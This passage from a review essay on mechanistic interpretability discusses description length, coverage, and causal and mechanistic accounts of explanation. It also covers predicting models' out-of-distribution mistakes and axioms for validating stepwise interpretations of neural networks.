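Their main theorem shows that the sum is an upper bound on the length of the explanation. The bound holds because describing the result of a mapping takes no greater length than describing the mapping and its input, and describing a whole takes no greater length than describing its parts and their arrangement. They also derive a *parsimony criterion* directly from the definition of the sum. A refinement does not increase the sum if and only if it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it adds interpretation complexity. Neither result guarantees that the explanation itself becomes shorter, because lowering an upper bound need not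 lower the quantity it bounds.

The harder problem is that only the representation complexity is easy to measure. Gauderis and colleagues prove that reducing it always helps if shorter representations are never harder to interpret, but they assume this condition, which is the claim that most needs support. They motivate it with a conjecture, called explanatory optimism, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. They also cite a theorem that every efficiently computable function breaks down into a manageable number of small functions. The theorem guarantees that such a decomposition exists, but it doesn't show that a trained network uses it. The paper contains no experiments on trained networks.

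Gauderis and colleagues place existing methods on a scale, according to how closely the new diagram has to follow the original network:

| Method | What has to match | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an input | There is no diagram | Any difference in mechanism |
| Analysis of attention heads | The architecture itself | Functions spread over several components |
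| Transcoders, which replace one block at a time with a sparser one | Each component | Patterns that involve several components |
| Attribution graphs, which trace features across layers | Only the whole network's behaviour | Where a part is located in the original |
| Weight-sparse transformers, trained to have few connections | Nothing | Any network that already exists |

A looser match lets researchers find more natural parts but makes it harder to connect those parts to the network they started with.

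### Coverage and accuracy

A decomposition can be accurate simply because it specifies very little. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One candidate algorithm adds the first two numbers and then the third. Another adds all three in a single step, so its only internal variable is the answer. This trivial algorithm had perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every layer, while in many of the middle layers every more specific algorithm was only partly accurate.

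Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different algorithms account for different inputs. They measure the strength of a hypothesis by its coverage, the share of inputs it assigns to a non-trivial algorithm. They report that on a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, single algorithms covered at most about half of the inputs if every swap had to succeed, while two combinations of algorithms covered 75 and 88 per cent. When only 80 per cent of the swaps had to succeed, even the single algorithms covered every input.

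Coverage doesn't count the bits needed to state which inputs go with which algorithm. The logic task has only 64 inputs, so a list of the correct answers takes 64 bits, while assigning each input to one of two algorithms or to the trivial model can take about 100. The combination of algorithms does more than the list, since it also predicts the results of swaps. But Pîslar and colleagues used the same swap results to sort the inputs and to measure accuracy. A short rule for when the network uses each algorithm would be much better evidence than an arbitrary list of inputs with the same coverage.

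### The choice of language

We can shorten the description of any function by giving it a name. If a language has a one-symbol name for a table of 10,000 coin tosses, describing that table takes one symbol. Zadrozny's claim that description length doesn't depend on the language, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't, is stronger than the theorem behind it. By that theorem, an object's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the languages. The constant is negligible for enormous objects but not for small ones. The theorem also doesn't apply to more limited languages, and Zadrozny had to add variables to his grammar notation before he could shorten his list of sentences.

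The choice matters for the linear classifier. If each box or wire took 80 bits to describe instead of 16, the single matrix would be the shortest at 2,288 bits, compared with 2,464 for the second diagram and 2,320 for the third. The third would still be shorter than the second because it has fewer boxes and wires and fewer parameters.

The best reply is to choose the language before looking at the network, count the bits needed to define any special vocabulary, and trust only large differences. Defining the name for the coin tosses then takes 10,000 bits. For hierarchical equality, a change of language would have to close a gap of nearly 9,900 bits to make the full table's description as short as the circuit's. Psychology may also help with the choice if the aim is for people to understand the result. The psychologists Fass and Feldman tested how people learn categories from examples and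 found that description length accounted well for their performance.

### Short descriptions of the wrong mechanism

The 125-bit description fits every network that solves hierarchical equality, including one that stores all 10,000 answers. A short description of the outputs therefore supports only the functional claim. A real example is the network that learned clock arithmetic with a Fourier transform. "Add the numbers and take the remainder" describes its answers very briefly, but doesn't describe how the network computes them.

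Researchers can respond by describing the results of many swaps as well as the outputs. Each result is true or false, so a plain list takes one bit per swap. With a decomposition that predicts the results, we only need to record its mistakes. At 99 per cent accuracy this takes about 0.08 bits per swap. At 60 per cent, the best score for groups of neurons in the trained equality network, it takes 0.97 bits, so the decomposition saves almost nothing.

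The description must also include the alignment map. The map in the proof of Theorem 1 is a lookup table at least as long as a list of the results. But a short program could produce such a map if it could run the network and try different activations until some gave the answer the algorithm required. Description length can therefore identify such a map as arbitrary only if the map has to be written out without access to the network. This is a further restriction on maps, and it needs its own justification.

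Gauderis and colleagues let researchers measure faithfulness on interventions as well as ordinary inputs. Their strict definition of a refinement also requires each original component to match some piece of the new diagram, which would exclude many short descriptions unrelated to the mechanism. In practice they require only that the whole network's behaviour match, so the triviality objection applies again.

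### Behaviour that does not compress

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that short descriptions of advanced models exist. They think a paragraph is unlikely to capture what a model with terabytes of weights does, and argue that if it could, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that recognising pedestrians would have been a solved problem long ago if simple rules were enough. They also warn that compression loses unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

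This may well be true of whole models, but it doesn't make description length a bad criterion. If no decomposition shortens the description, the criterion correctly implies that none is informative. Gauderis and colleagues likewise treat failure to find a compressive refinement as a sign that the network has no simpler interpretation.

Behaviour can also be partly compressible. If a network differs from the equality circuit on 100 of the 10,000 inputs, we can describe its behaviour exactly by stating the circuit in 125 bits and listing the exceptions in about 800 more, which is less than a tenth of the full table. Researchers also often want to explain only a single ability, such as how a language model adds two numbers, and that may have a short description even if everything the model knows about the world does not.

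The argument is more damaging to the hope that people will understand the result. Reducing a terabyte to a gigabyte makes a description a thousand times shorter, but nobody could keep a gigabyte in mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott are also right to worry about rare cases. Identifying one exceptional input among a million takes about 20 bits, so including or omitting the exception hardly changes the total description length, even if the network does something dangerous on that input. Anyone who cares about such inputs has to set a separate standard of accuracy for them.

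## Does an explanatory decomposition have to predict unseen behaviour?

Description length measures how well a decomposition summarises behaviour that researchers have already recorded, but they usually also want to know what the network will do with inputs they haven't tried. Whether a decomposition has to predict this to explain anything depends partly on what an explanation is. Interpretability researchers draw on two philosophical accounts of what an explanation is.

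### Interventions and mechanisms

In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward set out the interventionist account, on which an explanation identifies what one could change to alter the outcome. A falling barometer, for example, doesn't explain a storm, because pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain.

This account rules out decompositions that identify no internal state to alter, such as the table of 81 answers for hierarchical equality, even though the table describes a network's outputs correctly. It still allows alignment maps whose swaps have the predicted effects, such as those in Theorem 1, and it tends to allow Llama's supposed carry variable too.

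In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook defend a mechanistic account of explanation that philosophers developed for biology. On this account, an explanation shows how a system's parts work together to produce its behaviour. Researchers break the behaviour into simpler functions, locate each function in some part of the system, and may then rebuild the system to check the result.

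Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that respond to curves. Olah's team traced the connections into these neurons back through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. They concluded that the network builds lines from simple edge filters, and curves from lines. To check that the neurons weren't responding to particular curved objects, the team used artificial images and found that fill and colour made no difference. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the same plan, and it responded to images much as the original did.

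The mechanistic account is stricter about the disguised circuit for hierarchical equality, which computes the answer in one step and stores it in D2. No part of that circuit compares only A3 with A4, so B2 has no location unless any function of D1 and D2 can count as a part. But Kästner and Crook allow parts that are spread over many neurons, so they also need some limit on what counts as a part. The account also seems to allow the exact decomposition into single neurons, which are real parts and jointly produce the output. Kästner and Crook would answer that the parts have to be relevant to what someone wants to know, and they stress the importance of anticipating how a system will respond in new situations.

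CLIP, a model that matches images with text, shows why some researchers want explanations to predict unseen behaviour. It classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label with the word "phone" stuck to it. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this mistake, but researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made it easy to explain and predict.

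### Perfect control over known cases

A map can let someone perfectly control a network's behaviour on every input in a list without helping them predict its behaviour on an input outside the list. Geiger, Harding and Icard point to new inputs and further training, and add that most tasks are too loosely defined for any list of inputs to cover.

Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality when the first pair consists of shapes and the second of smiling or frowning faces. One hypothesis is that she uses the three-comparison circuit, and that some state in her mind plays the role of B2 by recording whether the two faces have the same expression. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the hypothesis predicts that she will succeed when arrows replace the faces, because she only has to treat the arrows as values of A3 and A4 and follow the same remaining steps. If she fails, Geiger,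 Harding and Icard would conclude that the original test missed the general ability, and that B2 represents sameness only within a limited domain.

She might instead have memorised the answers. With two shapes and two expressions, there are only 16 combinations. If each combination puts her in a different mental state, someone could match all 16 states to the circuit by the method of Theorem 1, but the match would have no entry for arrows. Similarly, when Sutter and colleagues aligned random language models with an algorithm, the alignments failed on sentences with new names.

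Geiger, Harding and Icard don't give a general test for whether a decomposition's parts are native to the way a system works, and they expect the right limits on mappings to differ between brains and machines and between tasks. So in practice, the best evidence that the parts are native may be that the decomposition extends to new inputs. But researchers have to choose those inputs in advance. Otherwise, a defender of the hypothesis could reply to any failure that arrows were never part of the task, and the argument would be as circular as Napoletano thought Szabó's was.

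Success on new inputs can mislead. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, discuss a test in which an animal sees two items and picks another pair with the same relation. Psychologists took success as evidence of reasoning about sameness, until Young and colleagues showed that some animals were responding to entropy, a measure of how varied a set is. A matching pair has an entropy of 0 bits and a mismatched pair has 1 bit, whatever the items are, so both strategies lead to the same choice for any new pair.

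The strategies can lead to different responses for larger sets. A set of four items has an entropy of about 0.8 bits if three match, compared with 2 bits if all four differ. An animal that responds to entropy should treat the set with three matching items as intermediate, whereas one that judges whether all four are the same should treat it as not the same. A useful test therefore needs new inputs for which the rival explanations predict different behaviour.

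### Predicting a model's mistakes

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether internal variables help predict when a language model will be wrong. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks, including the sentences with two names and questions about whether a price falls within a range. Then they changed details that shouldn't matter, such as writing prices in lira instead of dollars. The model became less accurate. Rephrasing the sentences with two names reduced its accuracy on them from 98 to 71 per cent.

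Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows for those sentences:

1. Use a rotation to find the directions that carry the algorithm's variable, which records whether the right name is the first or the second.
2. Run the model on a new sentence and record the variable's value.
3. Insert this value into runs on familiar sentences that the model completes correctly.
4. Count how often the model then picks the name in the same position as the one it picked in the new sentence.

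If the inserted value rarely has this effect, the model probably reached its answer to the new sentence in some other way. The method then predicts, without using the right answer, that the model's answer is wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence (the probability it gives its own answer) and with a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations at the last token of the prompt). The scores below are AUROCs for ranking right answers above wrong ones, so 0.5 is chance. For methods with several versions, the table shows the best one.

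| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Price range, another currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Following an instruction, increased length | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

Simulation did best in eight of the ten settings with changed inputs and improved on earlier methods by about 14 per cent on average.

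Variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted mistakes better, but this pattern did not hold near 100 per cent. Some representations in early layers had strong effects when swapped but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not it answers correctly. This finding supports Geiger, Harding and Icard, because variables that give equally good control can differ in how well they predict. Huang and colleagues recommend using prediction to choose between such variables.

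The method predicts only whether an answer is right, and only after the model has processed the input. Huang and colleagues tested no maps more flexible than rotations, so their results don't show whether the spurious variables found by more flexible maps would predict mistakes any worse. That comparison would be directly relevant to the triviality objection.

Simulation's advantage over confidence scores was smallest where researchers knew least about the mechanism. On ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, confidence scored 0.81 and simulation 0.79. The algorithm for this task describes how the model selects an option, but not how it works out the law or the algebra. Huang and colleagues write that tasks based on memorisation, including factual recall, favour confidence scores. Their results don't support this for factual recall, where simulation scored 0.92 on ordinary inputs and confidence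 0.84.

### Trying a circuit on other inputs

Researchers have often tested a circuit only on the kind of input they used to find it. Several papers from 2026 also test circuits on other kinds of input. *Certified Circuits* (2026), for example, takes circuits found on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and also scores them on shifted data.

The circuit in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) helps a language model choose between singular and plural verbs. It still worked for 13 subjects and 36 pairs of verb forms outside the original vocabulary. Activations from other sentence patterns had the right effect in the simplest pattern, but activations from the simplest pattern did not transfer to the others. Someone who tested only one direction could therefore easily have overestimated or underestimated how general the circuit is.

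*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses arithmetic problems in numeric form to locate a circuit, then measures how much models engage it on verbal versions of the problems. Models that didn't engage the circuit almost always failed on the verbal problems, but engaging it did not guarantee success. The measure helped predict which individual problems a model would solve, and did at least as well as probes trained on thousands of examples. A model presumably also has to turn the words into the right quantities before the circuit can use them, just as the child has to treat arrows as values of A3 and A4.

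*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer failure. The experiment kept the top 5 per cent of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much of the model's performance remained on two tasks. A circuit found on either task alone did not preserve performance on both, but a circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two did. So a small circuit for both tasks existed, and searching on one task missed it. The circuit found depends on the dataset as well as the model.

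### Networks that combine familiar parts

One might expect a network that handles new combinations of familiar parts to contain those parts. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested this with artificial tasks, each made from up to three of 16 modules. A module is a set of weights, and adding the chosen modules in given proportions produces a small network that defines the task. The researchers trained ordinary networks on some combinations and tested them on others. They also trained a linear decoder to recover the modules and their proportions from the networks' hidden activations.

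In one version, the network had to infer which task to perform from a few input-output examples alone. A linear decoder applied directly to these examples had an R² of −0.23, which is worse than always guessing the average. Applied to the third hidden layer, the decoder had an R² of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The network's own R² on new combinations was 0.97. The network had apparently inferred the modules from the examples and represented them in a simple form.

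The modules were harder to decode from networks that generalised worse. This held even when the input listed the modules explicitly, because the deeper layers lost the information. In four image generators, Redhardt and colleagues found a similar correlation between how well they could decode the concepts in a prompt and how often the generator combined those concepts correctly.

They also prove that the parts must be decodable from any system that generalises well. For example, suppose a network gives the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time across all tasks, and any two tasks share the same correct answer on less than 80 per cent of inputs. Then a decoder can identify the parts of at least 90 per cent of the tasks by comparing the network's answers with the correct answers for every possible task and choosing the closest match.

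But such a decoder uses only the network's outputs, so it would work equally well on a network that had memorised every task. The theorem therefore supports only the functional claim. The finding that a linear decoder works on the hidden layers is more informative about how the network is organised, but Redhardt and colleagues did not intervene to check that the network uses the information the decoder extracts.

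A network may also fail to generalise because of its training data. If one group of modules never appears together with the rest, different families of tasks can fit all the training data but give different answers for the missing combinations. No network could then work out the right answers from the data alone.

### Testing the parts together

A decomposition can describe each part well and still go wrong when the descriptions are joined. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms that test for this. They treat the network as a chain of components and the interpretation as an equally long chain of steps that people can understand. At each stage, an abstraction function α translates activations into symbols, such as a list of clauses, and a concretisation function γ translates symbols back into activations. Each axiom has to hold on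 a share of at least 1 − ε of the inputs:

| Axiom | What to run | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The interpretation, from the input up to stage i | The network's activations at stage i, translated by α |
| Component equivalence | Only step i of the interpretation, starting from the network's own translated state | The network's activations at stage i, translated by α |
| Prefix replaceability | The interpretation up to stage i, then γ, then the rest of the network | The network's usual output |
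| Component replaceability | The network with only step i replaced | The network's usual output |

The component axioms start each step from the network's real state, while the prefix axioms start it from the interpretation's own earlier results, including any mistakes. If each of twenty steps is wrong on a different 5 per cent of inputs, every component passes at ε = 0.05, but the whole chain could be wrong on every input.

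Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "a or b" and "not a or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies all of them. Their problems had ten conditions and up to five letters, so each had at most 32 choices to check. The model was right 99.76 per cent of the time.

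The interpretation has three steps. The first block parses the text into a list of conditions. In the second block, 34 neurons check whether particular choices satisfy the list. The output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

The first step matched the network on every test problem, as long as "a or b" counted as the same condition as "b or a". For the neurons they tried two descriptions. A simple one makes each neuron active if any of a certain set of choices works. A more complicated one uses decision trees, which can also represent choices that make a neuron less active. The error rates are upper limits at 95 per cent confidence:

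| Error | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Changes the network's output when substituted | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The description that was much worse at predicting the neurons would have scored higher on a test of outputs alone. Interchange intervention accuracy has the same limitation.

Even the low error rates for outputs depended on a correction. In the descriptions, a neuron counts as active above 0.5, but Palumbo and colleagues had to set the active neurons to 2 when they put the result back into the network. Without this correction, the simple description changed about 13 per cent of the outputs and the decision trees about 25 per cent. The network seems to depend on how active the neurons are, which neither description records.

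Palumbo and colleagues also tested the known account of a network that does clock arithmetic with a Fourier transform. The account passed when they treated two states at one intermediate step as equal if the states had the same later effects. When they compared rounded values instead, it failed on essentially every input. Defining states by their effects makes agreement easier to reach, as it did for Zadrozny's functions, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens the test.

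The axioms place no limit on α and γ, so a version of Theorem 1 applies. Suppose that at each stage, different inputs put the network in different states. Then α can look up which input produced a state and return whatever symbol the chosen algorithm has at that point. γ can return any activations that lead the network to the algorithm's answer. If such activations exist, any algorithm with the right outputs and number of steps satisfies all four axioms perfectly.

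In practice, a lookup table would fail when tested on new inputs. Palumbo and colleagues settled the details of α and γ on one set of problems and measured the errors on another, for which a lookup table would have no entries. However, both sets came from the same random process, so passing the axioms doesn't guarantee that an explanation will hold for other kinds of problems.

### Explanatory faithfulness

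*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a given distribution of data, to the extent that its intermediate results at each layer closely match the model's activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation has something definite to match because a trained network contains learned structure that produces its answers.

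The definition is close to prefix equivalence and needs a similar translation. A label such as "same" can't match a list of activations until someone specifies how to compare them, and an arbitrary alignment map can enter at this step. A complete copy of the network also satisfies the definition perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also need their view that an explanation is a compression that helps people understand.

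An explanation is faithful relative to a distribution of inputs, so faithfulness alone does not require it to predict behaviour outside that distribution. An account of how the child reasons about faces could be fully faithful for faces without predicting what she will do with arrows.

### Prediction without explanation, and the reverse

Predicting a network's behaviour isn't sufficient to explain it. A copy of the network predicts all its outputs without explaining them. Confidence scores also predict mistakes without describing any mechanism, and in one of the settings above they predicted mistakes better than the internal variables did.

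Predicting unseen behaviour can still be necessary. The relevant predictions are those that follow from the proposed parts, including what will happen if someone changes one. We can use the variable in the two-name task, but not a confidence score, to predict which name the model will choose after a swap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a predictor without an explanation to an oracle, which people can trust only for outside reasons such as its track record. A track record may not carry over to new conditions. When Huang and colleagues changed the language of the two-name sentences, the score for confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.77, while the score for simulation stayed above 0.99.

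The requirement to predict unseen behaviour is harder to defend when a network has memorised its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models sometimes do this, or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. A faithful account of such a network is a list of what it has stored, which predicts little about its behaviour on other inputs. It would be odd to reject a true account because the network has no general method to describe.

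The memorisation account makes some predictions. If the child has memorised 16 answers and has no other method, she should do no better than chance with arrows, whereas the three-comparison circuit wrongly predicts that she will succeed. Changing one stored answer should also leave the other 15 unchanged. To predict her answer to each pair of arrows, we would need to know how she treats unfamiliar objects, which the list doesn't include.

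How much a decomposition has to predict depends on what someone uses it to explain. If they explain only how a network handles the 81 arrangements of three shapes, they don't have to predict what it will do with a fourth shape. But the claim that the network compares objects in general implies a prediction about a fourth shape, so a test with one could prove the claim wrong.
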